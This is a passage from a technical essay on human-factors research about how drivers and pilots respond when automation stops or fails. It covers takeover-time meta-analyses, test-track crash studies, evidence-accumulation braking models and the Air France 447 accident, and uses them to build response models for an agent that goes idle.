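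Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is the degree of automation). They accepted the null result but denied that the study had properly tested the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to their five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and remained sceptical that the effect applies to complex work.

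The effect is plausible for novices and uncertain for experts. In either case, a correlation between rankings can't be used as a probability in a response model. It gives a modeller reason to expect more trouble from an agent that acts than from one that advises, but it doesn't measure how much more.

### Looking straight at it

Almost all the studies so far used tasks on a screen, where missing a fault hurts nobody. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, used a real car on a test track in Sweden. The automation was partly simulated, with a safety driver in the back seat, but it appeared highly reliable to participants in the front. They supervised it for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h.

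Then the road went over a crest, and a stationary object came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The leading car soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane to reveal it when it was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The object was a garbage bag for some participants and an inflatable car for others. The participant's car kept going without braking or giving a warning.

Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. All the drivers had received instructions about the system's limits, including that it might not handle objects in the lane, and 60 of the 76 had attended a classroom training session. Reminders during the drive had kept their eyes on the road.

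The automation stayed on, but it held its lane and speed when it should have done something else. For the driver, this is much the same as an agent going idle while its last command stays in force.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back through the video to time each driver's reactions. Drivers who crashed were generally later to look surprised, take hold of the wheel and steer. Of the drivers who crashed, a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help, as 9 of the 30 drivers under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it.

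Trust made a much bigger difference. After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. Both groups looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds.

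Pipkorn and colleagues explain this by what drivers expect to see. As a car approaches an object, the object grows in the driver's view. Someone driving by hand reacts when it grows more than expected. Someone who expects the automation to brake also expects the object to grow for a while first, so they see no reason to act yet. By the time it is clear that the car isn't going to brake, it may be too close to avoid the object. Consistent with this explanation, 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act.

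However, they said so after crashing, and they also rated their trust afterward. Somebody who has just driven into a garbage bag has an obvious reason to report having trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat trust as associated with crashing and don't claim that it was the cause. The timings are more reliable because they come from video, although only one person coded it.

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a companion test-track experiment in which the car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. Every driver resumed control and none hit anything. They drove about as well as they did after a period of manual driving.

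The takeover request may not be the only reason these drivers did well. They also didn't have to supervise the automation, and their longest automated stretch seems to have been about 15 minutes instead of 30. Pipkorn compares the result with simulator studies in which drivers did worse, and thinks the most likely reason for the difference is that her drivers got the request before they could see the hazard. A request that arrives at the same time as the emergency may work much less well.

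### The probability of no response

For a response model, the 28% figure mixes up two groups. Some drivers did nothing at all, and others steered too late. The late ones belong with the takeover times of people who do respond. If π is the share of people who never respond, and F(t) is the share of the remainder who have taken over by time t, then

P(no response by time t) = π + (1 − π) · (1 − F(t))

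As t grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but π stays the same. If π is 13% and the time budget is long enough for 90% of the others, the chance of no response in time is 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.1, or about 22%.

The figures from Pipkorn and colleagues give a rough estimate of π for a visible hazard with no warning. About 10 of the 76 drivers neither steered nor braked. The table uses 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how far a proportion from a small sample could be from the true one.

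| Drivers on the test track | Neither steered nor braked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 76 (13%) | 7% to 23% |
| High trust | 10 of 46 (22%) | 12% to 36% |
| Low trust | 0 of 26 (0%) | 0% to 13% |
| Garbage bag, second of the two experiments | 5 of 30 (17%) | 7% to 34% |
| Inflatable car, second of the two experiments | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1% to 17% |

Even a zero in this table is compatible with a true rate above 10%. These samples are too small for a designer to determine whether π is 1% or 0.1%.

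These drivers also had their eyes on the road, because the experimenters kept reminding them. On an ordinary trip, some people will be looking elsewhere. If q is the chance that a person sees in time the sign that the system has stopped, and u is the chance that someone who sees it realises they have to act, then π is roughly 1 − qu. On the test track, u was about 0.87. If q is 0.9, π rises to about 22%, not counting people who realise they have to act but respond too slowly.

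There is no general value for q. In another experiment in the 1992 report, automation ran one of people's three tasks while they noted small irregularities in it. They reported 50% of the irregularities for steering, 40% for the meters and only 25% for fuel management, the most complicated task. They gave these reports after the block ended, so they may have forgotten some irregularities they had noticed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the existing findings for cars as mixed, though some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road with the automation on.

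The modeller also should not treat each moment as an independent chance to notice. Suppose people catch half of all ten-second faults. If each ten seconds were an independent chance, fewer than 2% of people would still be unaware of a continuing stop after a minute. But the same 50% would result if half the people caught every fault and the other half never caught any, and then half would still be unaware after a minute, or an hour. The people who did nothing on the test track suggest that real groups include some who never notice, which is why the formula has to include π separately.

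The first estimate of π depends on the person's role. For someone supervising a system that can stop silently, the test-track figures are a reasonable first guess. For someone on standby who gets an early takeover request, π should be much lower, though the companion experiment is too small to show that it is zero. If nobody is at the controls, or the person at the controls could never do the task by hand, π is 1 for that role and any response has to come from somebody else.

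The modeller then adjusts q for conditions, lowering it when the sign that people must act is inconspicuous. Drivers facing the garbage bag looked surprised two seconds later than those facing the inflatable car. More of them also failed to steer, although that difference could be due to chance. Studies of people watching sets of dials have found that a dial's position and prominence affect how often they look at it, so a status light in the corner of a dashboard should have a lower q than one in front of the driver.

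A long period of uninterrupted automation also raises π, and occasionally giving the task back to the person seems to lower it. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) found that people monitored the automation better when the system reallocated tasks between machine and person, whether it followed a plan or responded to the person's performance. In the 1992 report, people who switched between automated and manual control every ten minutes showed no lasting loss when they took the task back.

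Sometimes the car can observe the condition directly. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) studied how 54 of the test-track drivers behaved before the hazard appeared. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road less, to fix their gaze narrowly on its centre, or to respond slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined all three signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but it was based on only 54 people. If it works for others, a car with an eye tracker could use a different π for each driver and update it during the trip.

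The effect of what people have heard about a system is less clear. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people training that either matched or misstated what their car could do. On public roads, drivers trained to expect more of the car took their hands off the wheel more often, whatever it could actually do. Yet neither the training nor the car's abilities affected how fast people responded to a surprise on the test track. When a slow vehicle suddenly appeared ahead, several drivers in every group didn't brake and relied on the cruise control instead. Not braking is a mistake only if the cruise control can't handle the situation, so counting every such driver as a failure would make π too high.

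The surprise made drivers in all the groups more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road afterwards. π should therefore be lower for a second stop than for the first, at least for a while. A designer who estimates π by repeatedly switching the system off in front of the same volunteers will get a figure that is too low for anyone who has never seen the system fail.

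## How long drivers take to resume control

Many drivers who take over after the automation stops do so too late. A response model therefore needs both π, the share of people who never take over, and F(t), the share of the rest who have taken over within t seconds. Researchers have collected a lot of data on takeover times in cars, mostly in driving simulators and mostly after a takeover request.

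### What 129 studies found about takeover requests

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Many of the studies counted a driver as braking once the pedal had moved 10% of the way, and as steering once the wheel had turned two degrees.

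The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Much of that range is due to differences in what the drivers had to do. In one experiment by De Winter and colleagues, people had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds to do so. When Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, the drivers took 19.8 seconds.

Experiments differ in many ways, so the best evidence about causes comes from studies that changed only one thing. The table shows the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found in such comparisons. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

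| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
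| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Drivers take much longer to resume control when they are holding a device than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen, probably because they have to put the device down and reach for the wheel. A dashboard icon alone is a poor way to ask a driver to take over, because a driver who is reading may not see it. Once a request includes a sound or vibration, refining it further seems to make little difference. Requests that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers respond any faster, although they could still help drivers respond well.

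In 92 of the 129 studies behind these averages, the same people drove in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from people who had just practised. A driver taking over for the first time could easily be a second slower than the averages suggest.

### Working out an estimate

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 520 averages. It predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, to which each condition adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose a driver on standby is watching a film on a mounted screen when the car sounds an alarm, with less than eight seconds to go before a collision. No other road users affect the decision. The calculation is then

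1.0620 + 0.2850 − 0.2129 + 0.0975 − 0.4658 = 0.7658

The first number is the model's starting value. The others are for a car that lets its driver stop watching the road, an audible request to take over, a visual task and high urgency. The exponential of 0.7658 gives an estimate of 2.15 seconds. If the driver is holding the screen, the model adds 0.2310, which gives 0.9968 and an estimate of 2.71 seconds.

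Because the model works with logarithms, each effect multiplies the takeover time. Holding the device lengthens any takeover by about 26%, or 0.56 seconds here. With no urgency, the film-watcher's estimate rises to 3.43 seconds, and holding the device adds 0.89 seconds to that.

Even so, the estimate is rough, because studies differ in ways the model's variables do not explain. The variance of these differences is 0.1357, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.45 in either direction. Two studies with the same values for the model's variables could easily report means of 1.5 and 3.1 seconds. A designer who has data from the actual car should prefer it to the regression.

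### More time, slower drivers

People with longer time budgets take over later. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Heikki Summala drew for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers *can* respond and how fast they *want* to. Drivers respond as fast as they can when a collision is three seconds away, but when their motorway exit is a minute away, they sensibly check their mirrors and adjust their seat first.

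The same distinction might explain why the pooled studies show no consistent effect of age, even though reactions slow with age. If takeover times mostly reflect how soon people choose to act, a cautious 70-year-old could take over as early as a relaxed 25-year-old with quicker reflexes.

A takeover time measured with one time budget can't simply be reused with another. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), lists an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over. Their mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Drivers given 15 seconds took one second longer than those given three, but they had almost 12 seconds left when they took over, compared with less than one for the others.

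### The people missing from the average

A participant who never reacts has no takeover time, so researchers leave that person out of the mean. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers take over after 2.5 seconds on average, and the other ten are still idle when a seven-second time budget runs out. The reported mean is 2.5 seconds. Even if researchers counted the ten as seven seconds each, the mean would rise only to 2.95 seconds, which still sounds safe. The time budget also hides part of F(t), because someone who would have acted after eight seconds looks the same as someone who would never have acted.

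An average is also a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, even among those who do respond. Körber and colleagues (2016), whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, gave drivers seven seconds to take over. Young drivers with no other task took an average of 3.32 seconds in medium traffic (standard deviation 1.44) and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic (standard deviation 1.17). If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail and often suits response times, about 2.3% of drivers in medium traffic would need more than seven seconds, compared with 1.1% in heavy traffic, even though the average was lower in medium traffic.

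Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically skewed to the right, so a modeller who uses a normal distribution will probably underestimate the share of slow drivers. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the medium-traffic group would put only 0.5% of drivers beyond seven seconds.

Across the studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, so groups that are slower on average also tend to vary more. But they warn that their data can't be used to determine how likely a crash is or how much time is enough, because accidents may depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

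### What the newer reviews add

Liang and colleagues looked at the time budgets that researchers had recommended after their experiments. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended budget exceeded the mean takeover time by an average of 6.00 seconds. Most of the recommended budget is therefore for slower drivers and for what people have to do after they take the wheel.

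They also describe an inverted U. Outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, then worsen when the budget is unnecessarily long, partly because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They describe this pattern only qualitatively and don't say where outcomes start to worsen. If they are right, a much earlier warning could raise π slightly while giving everyone else more time.

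The other recent review is harder to reconcile with earlier work. NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens, announced it as Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies. Sekadakis's doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, gives a regression for mean takeover time. Each extra second of time budget adds 0.111 seconds, and a head-up display, which projects information in front of the driver, subtracts 0.934 seconds. Those results are plausible, but the regression also shows an urgent takeover adding 2.318 seconds and each step up in traffic volume subtracting 0.684 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both.

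The urgency result is hard to believe as a causal effect, because it would mean that urgency alone delays drivers by more than the whole 2.15 seconds in the example above. A regression across studies compares different laboratories, cars and instructions, so something else about the urgent scenarios may have slowed people down. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared studies. Takeovers that needed a complex decision appeared faster than simple ones, apparently because the complex scenes were also more urgent. Comparisons within single experiments are better evidence about urgency, and they show that people respond faster when the situation is more urgent.

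Sekadakis complains that studies define takeover differently and often leave out measures of variability, which a modeller needs to estimate the tail of F(t).

### When nothing announces the stop

An obvious way to model a silent failure is to add a delay to the takeover times for announced stops. Zhang and colleagues found an average difference of 0.58 seconds between takeover times with and without a request, which suggests that the delay could be short.

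McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, studied how 64 drivers in a simulator resumed control from an automated car. The car travelled at 65 mph, one second behind the vehicle in front. After five miles, the vehicle in front either braked or changed lanes, revealing a stalled car. At that moment, half the drivers received an alarm and a visual request to take over, while the rest received no signal.

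The median takeover time was longer without a signal in every scenario, but the differences were not statistically significant. The urgency of the scenario mattered much more. However, the researchers had told all the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and they call the result a "best case scenario" for silent failures. They also excluded 11 of the 256 drives because they ended in a crash, though these are among the most informative drives for studying late responses.

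The alarm in this experiment sounded only when the danger appeared, so it gave an attentive driver little new information. An earlier request, as in Pipkorn's test-track experiment, also gives people more time. The small difference between alerted and silent failures here therefore doesn't show that early warnings are of little use.

Alambeigi and McDonald (2023) later analysed what appears to be the same experiment in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence and Scenario*, and found that the missing alarm did more harm after the takeover than before it. They estimated that silent failures lengthened the average takeover time by too little to matter much in practice, but made the drivers' manoeuvres more violent and reduced the minimum time-to-collision (the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing), both by enough to affect safety.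 A response model that only adds a fraction of a second to the takeover time would miss most of this harm.

In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation* (2019), Louw, Kuo and colleagues studied failures that were harder to spot. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) Thirty drivers sat in a moving simulator while the automation drove along a motorway at 70 mph. The automation switched off twelve times per driver and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees each time. A dashboard display changed, but no alarm sounded.

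Drivers took over after all 360 failures. π could still be above zero on an ordinary trip, because written instructions had warned these drivers that the system would fail, and it did so every one to three minutes. They got faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds for the first failure of a given kind to 1.57 for the third. Searching for arrows on a touchscreen made them about 0.7 seconds slower, and 35 of the 50 times a car left its lane were during that task.

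Drivers took an average of 1.52 seconds to respond on curves and 2.41 seconds on straight stretches, yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on curves. When a car stops steering on a curve, the problem is clearer to the driver, but the car leaves the lane sooner and takes more effort to correct. Comparing takeover times alone can therefore make the more dangerous situation look safer, because the danger depends on how much time is left when the driver acts.

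### How much time is left

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured that remaining time directly. Their simulated car drove round a bend at about 18 mph, then began to steer slightly wrong without warning and drifted towards the edge of the road. The driver took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers varied the steering error to create 28 kinds of failure, the fastest of which would take the car off the road in just over two seconds and the slowest in nearly 20. Each of the 20 volunteers did 192 trials.

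Here the time budget, B, is the time from the failure until the car would leave the road if nobody steered. The safety margin, M, is how much of that time is left when the driver takes over. On average,

M = 0.33 + 0.36 × B

With a budget of four seconds, the margin is 0.33 + 1.44 = 1.77 seconds, so the response took the other 2.23 seconds. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Time budget | Response time | Safety margin |
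|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |
| 4 s | 2.23 s | 1.77 s |
| 8 s | 4.79 s | 3.21 s |

Each extra second of time budget adds 0.64 seconds to drivers' response time and 0.36 seconds to their margin. This puts them between people with a fixed reaction time, whose margin would grow by the full second, and people who always wait until the car is a fixed number of seconds from the edge, whose margin would not change.

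That is much more than after an announced stop. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 12 more seconds of warning lengthened the response by only one second, about 0.08 seconds per extra second, and Sekadakis's regression gives 0.111. The tasks were very different, but a simple explanation is that an alarm is equally loud however much time is left, whereas a car that is drifting slowly gives the driver less to notice. Drivers therefore keep most of the extra time as a safety margin after an announcement, but spend most of it finding out that something is wrong after a silent failure.

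Assuming a fixed response time distorts an impact penalty. Suppose an agent's action halves the time budget from four seconds to two. If the simulated driver always takes 2.23 seconds to respond, the driver now acts 0.23 seconds after the car has left the road. According to the formula, the average driver responds in 0.95 seconds and still has 1.05 seconds left. The fixed response time therefore makes the action look far more harmful than it is. For the same reason, it exaggerates the benefit of an action that lengthens the budget.

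Margins also vary widely around their averages. When one driver faced the same failure repeatedly, the standard deviation of the margin was about 8% of the time budget, or roughly 0.3 seconds for a four-second budget. When the model predicts the margin for a new driver, the standard deviation is about 30% of the mean. Variation within the same driver accounts for about 61% of that spread and differences between drivers for about 35%. Most of the remainder is uncertainty about the model's parameters. Selecting quick drivers therefore wouldn't eliminate slow responses, because a driver who usually responds quickly may sometimes respond slowly.

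Mole and colleagues then simulated how often drivers would take over too late, which they defined as having less than half a second left. With a two-second budget, drivers were too late in 1.3% of failures, or 4.4% when they were also counting letters they heard, a task that occupies the mind but not the eyes. With budgets above four seconds, the rates were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

The researchers regard these rates as a lower bound because most of the study's simplifications made the job easier. There was no traffic, the drivers were looking ahead, and they had practised on dozens of failures. However, the lack of motion and engine noise could have slowed them down a little.

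To estimate the effect of surprise, the researchers added one second to every response, since Zhang and colleagues had found that people take about that much longer on their first takeover. They tested this delay on two typical British bends where the car stops turning and goes straight on. The budget is 1.6 seconds on the rural road and 2.7 seconds on the motorway. With the delay, more than 75% of failures ended with the car off the road. This is because, by the formula, the average margin on the motorway bend is 1.30 seconds, and a one-second delay reduces it to 0.30, which is already too late for the average driver. A small error in the assumed delay can therefore change the baseline from a driver who nearly always copes to one who usually doesn't.

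### What makes a driver brake

Mole and colleagues' formula describes one kind of steering failure, but designers will often need predictions for situations that nobody has tested. Knowing what drivers respond to helps in making those predictions. When the danger is an object ahead, much of what drivers respond to is looming, the growth of the object in their view.

An object of width W at distance s fills an angle of about W/s. If the gap closes at speed c, that angle grows at a rate of Wc/s². Dividing the growth rate by the angle leaves

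looming = c/s = 1 / time-to-collision

A driver can therefore judge the time left without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. If a car is 100 metres away and the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, looming is 0.2 per second and a collision is five seconds away. At 50 metres, looming has doubled to 0.4.

The simplest theory would be that drivers brake once looming passes a fixed level. Evidence-accumulation models assume instead that drivers add up what they see over time and act when the total is large enough. A weak signal that lasts can then have the same effect as a strong, brief one. McDonald and colleagues used this version:

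dA/dt = kε − M + noise

A is the accumulated evidence, and the driver brakes when A reaches 1. The error ε is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming they expected. The gain k sets how strongly the error counts, and M is a constant, unrelated here to the safety margin. The values k = 7.7 and M = −0.3 best matched the study's drivers.

Without noise, a steady error of 0.05 per second raises A by 0.685 per second, so the driver brakes after about 1.5 seconds. An error of 0.2 raises A by 1.84 per second, and the driver brakes after about half a second. In the less urgent case, the driver responds later but to a smaller error. Mole and colleagues found the same pattern in steering and suggest the same explanation.

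The model fit the observed braking times better than a lognormal curve did, scoring 0.06 against the curve's 0.15 on a measure of mismatch where zero is perfect. The comparison isn't decisive, because the model has three adjustable parameters and the curve has two, and the researchers compared them on the same data they had used to fit the model. The model's main advantage for an inaction rollout is that the simulated driver reacts to the car's motion. If an agent speeds up before going idle, looming grows faster and the driver brakes sooner, without the designer having to choose a new response time.

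Because the fitted value of M is negative, A rises by 0.3 per second even when there is no error, so the simulated driver would brake after about 3.3 seconds on average. The constant may represent cues that the equation leaves out, such as brake lights. A modeller should start the process only when the hazardous event begins, and shouldn't use it to estimate π, because every driver in this model eventually brakes. The rollout must also carry A forward from one step to the next, along with how long an alarm has been sounding.

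*How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen, Forcolin et al., 2019) used a simulator to compare two explanations for why automation would make drivers brake later. Drivers used either ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, or adaptive cruise control, which is also supposed to brake for the vehicle ahead but failed to do so, without warning. They braked later with the adaptive system.

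One model assumes that drivers ignore the looming they would see if the system were about to brake. Pipkorn and colleagues gave the same explanation for why 28% of drivers on the test track hit an object they were looking at. The other model assumes that monitoring makes drivers less alert, which lowers the gain. Both models initially predicted responses that were too slow, but they matched the delays after the researchers adjusted them. The first model had an advantage because it could predict the average delay with the same parameters that fitted ordinary cruise control.

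The two explanations lead to different baselines. If expectations cause the delay, drivers learn to wait longer when a system regularly brakes late, so the system's past behaviour affects how people respond when it stops acting. If low alertness causes the delay, the length of the drive matters more.

### From first touch to full control

Drivers may need up to 40 seconds after first touching the wheel or pedal to return to normal control, according to earlier research that McDonald and colleagues cite.

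They also measured how braking builds up. In urgent scenarios, their best-fitting curve starts from a deceleration of 0.4 m/s², increases it by 4.25 m/s² every second and levels off at 7.4 m/s². A driver following this curve therefore reaches full braking about 1.6 seconds after first pressing the pedal. By then, a simulated driver who braked at full strength immediately would be going about 21 km/h slower. That can decide whether the car hits the obstacle, even though both drivers have the same takeover time. The curve fitted individual drivers much less well in the less urgent scenarios, because people tended to brake more than once.

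The modeller also has to choose what the simulated driver does. McDonald and colleagues examined 286 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a US study of ordinary manual driving. In 249, the driver only braked, and in the other 37 the driver braked and then steered. Whether there was a clear path to steer into was one of the best predictors of which the driver did. Having every simulated driver swerve perfectly would make the baseline safer than it should be.

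In the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had more time to take over generally swerved and braked less sharply and crashed less often. Doing another task made their control worse, even when it hardly delayed the takeover. A more alarming signal that speeds up the first response doesn't necessarily make the driver safer, because a driver who responds quickly may be panicking.

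### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all these figures come from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite a report on 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the pooled studies.

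The manufacturers' figures probably come from test drivers, who are paid to watch for trouble, so they don't show that ordinary drivers are twice as fast on the road as in a simulator. Real danger may well make people act faster, since nobody gets hurt in a simulator. But people in a simulator usually know that something is going to happen, which would tend to make them faster there. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators may give the wrong number of seconds but can still show correctly which conditions make people slower.

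*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, by Wang and Zhou (2026), uses a much larger sample from real traffic. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips of driver-assistance systems switching off, from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off. The drivers were supposed to be supervising throughout. Wang and Zhou analyzed 6,206 cases in which the driver carried on in the same lane or behind the same traffic, and excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes and red lights.

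In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the system was still on. The median gap between the driver's action and disengagement was only 0.08 seconds, because pressing the brake is a normal way to switch such a system off. Even so, takeover time can't be measured from disengagement, because it would be negative for most of these takeovers.

The danger often continued to grow after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

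This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. When a car closes in on another at a steady speed, the time-to-collision falls by one second every second, whoever is driving. It rises only when the car's deceleration relative to the one ahead is greater than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. For a 40-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². A driver who has just touched the brake isn't yet slowing that much. The recordings also don't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

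Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, meaning that the car had stopped closing in or the time-to-collision had recovered. About a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds. A rollout that ends at the driver's first action would often miss the most dangerous moment.

The dataset is also useful for modelling how people brake once they have control. Using 822 takeovers in which the car went on following the same vehicle, Wang and Zhou fitted the rule

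deceleration = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × looming

where v is the car's speed. At 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, looming is 0.125 and the rule gives about 1.9 m/s². When they tested it on drivers it hadn't been fitted to, the typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres. That was with the other vehicle's actual movements supplied. When the model had to predict those as well, the error rose to 1.84 metres.

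They then applied the rule to the period before the takeover, to see whether drivers step in when the system lets looming grow more than a human would. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming went with about 20% higher odds that the driver would switch the system off in the next quarter-second. This fits the idea that people react when something differs from what they expect, but adding excess looming to a model that already included current looming and closing speed improved its predictions only slightly.

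These results don't give a designer F(t) for an unexpected stop. Most of these drivers apparently chose to take over while the system was still running because they had already noticed something they didn't like, so their timing doesn't show how fast people respond to a stop they didn't expect. Some of the other 34.4%, who braked or steered only at or after the switch, may have faced a real stop, but others probably pressed the cancel button first, and the timing alone doesn't separate them.

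The selection also excludes the worst cases. A driver who should step in but keeps waiting for the car to brake leaves the system on and so produces no clip.

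## What pilots do when automation hands back an aircraft

Taking over quickly can be worse than not taking over at all. On 1 June 2009, a copilot on Air France flight 447 took control of the Airbus A330 as soon as its autopilot disconnected. Researchers measuring takeover times would have classed his response as fast, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

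A response model with only π and F(t) would count that takeover as a success. The model also needs a probability that the person who takes over does something harmful.

### Air France 447

The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and near the top of a cloud layer. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots at the controls. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed.

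Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds suddenly disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which sets engine power. The flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft in normal law, but not in alternate law.

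The angle at which a wing meets the air is called the angle of attack. When it is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces the angle.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm sounds. The copilot flying says "I have the controls", then pulls the nose up while correcting a roll to the right |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and briefly again three seconds later |
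| 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
| 46 s | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot selects full power and pulls the nose up |
| 92 s | The other copilot takes control, but the first takes it back almost immediately |
| 97 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
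| About 2 min 12 s | The pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The BEA readily explains the pilot's first pull on the stick. The aircraft had rolled 8.4 degrees in two seconds, the display falsely showed a loss of about 300 feet of altitude, and the alarm had startled him. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. The investigators found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. Before the autopilot disconnected, he had wanted to climb above the cloud, and they suggest he may have carried on with that plan more or less unconsciously.

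The pilots nearly stabilized the aircraft. The other copilot told him several times to descend, and 44 seconds after the disconnection the nose had dropped to about six degrees above the horizon and the roll was under control. Then the stall warning returned and he pulled up again.

He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The wind noise and shaking could have suggested this, and an arrow on his speed display indicated acceleration. A pilot who is going too fast should reduce power and raise the nose, and he did both at various points. But he also selected full power, which is part of the procedure for a stall at low altitude. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning became continuous, and the BEA thinks this noise may have kept the crew from recognising the warning.

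The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. Lowering the nose restored the readings and set off the warning again. At least twice, the pilot reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it. A modeller therefore can't assume that people will correct a mistake given enough time, because the feedback may reward the mistake.

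### If nobody had touched the stick

The BEA also simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually further to the left, but its pitch (the angle of its nose) and altitude would have changed little, so doing nothing would have been safer over that period than what the pilot did. The simulation went no further because its model was valid only within conditions known from flight tests.

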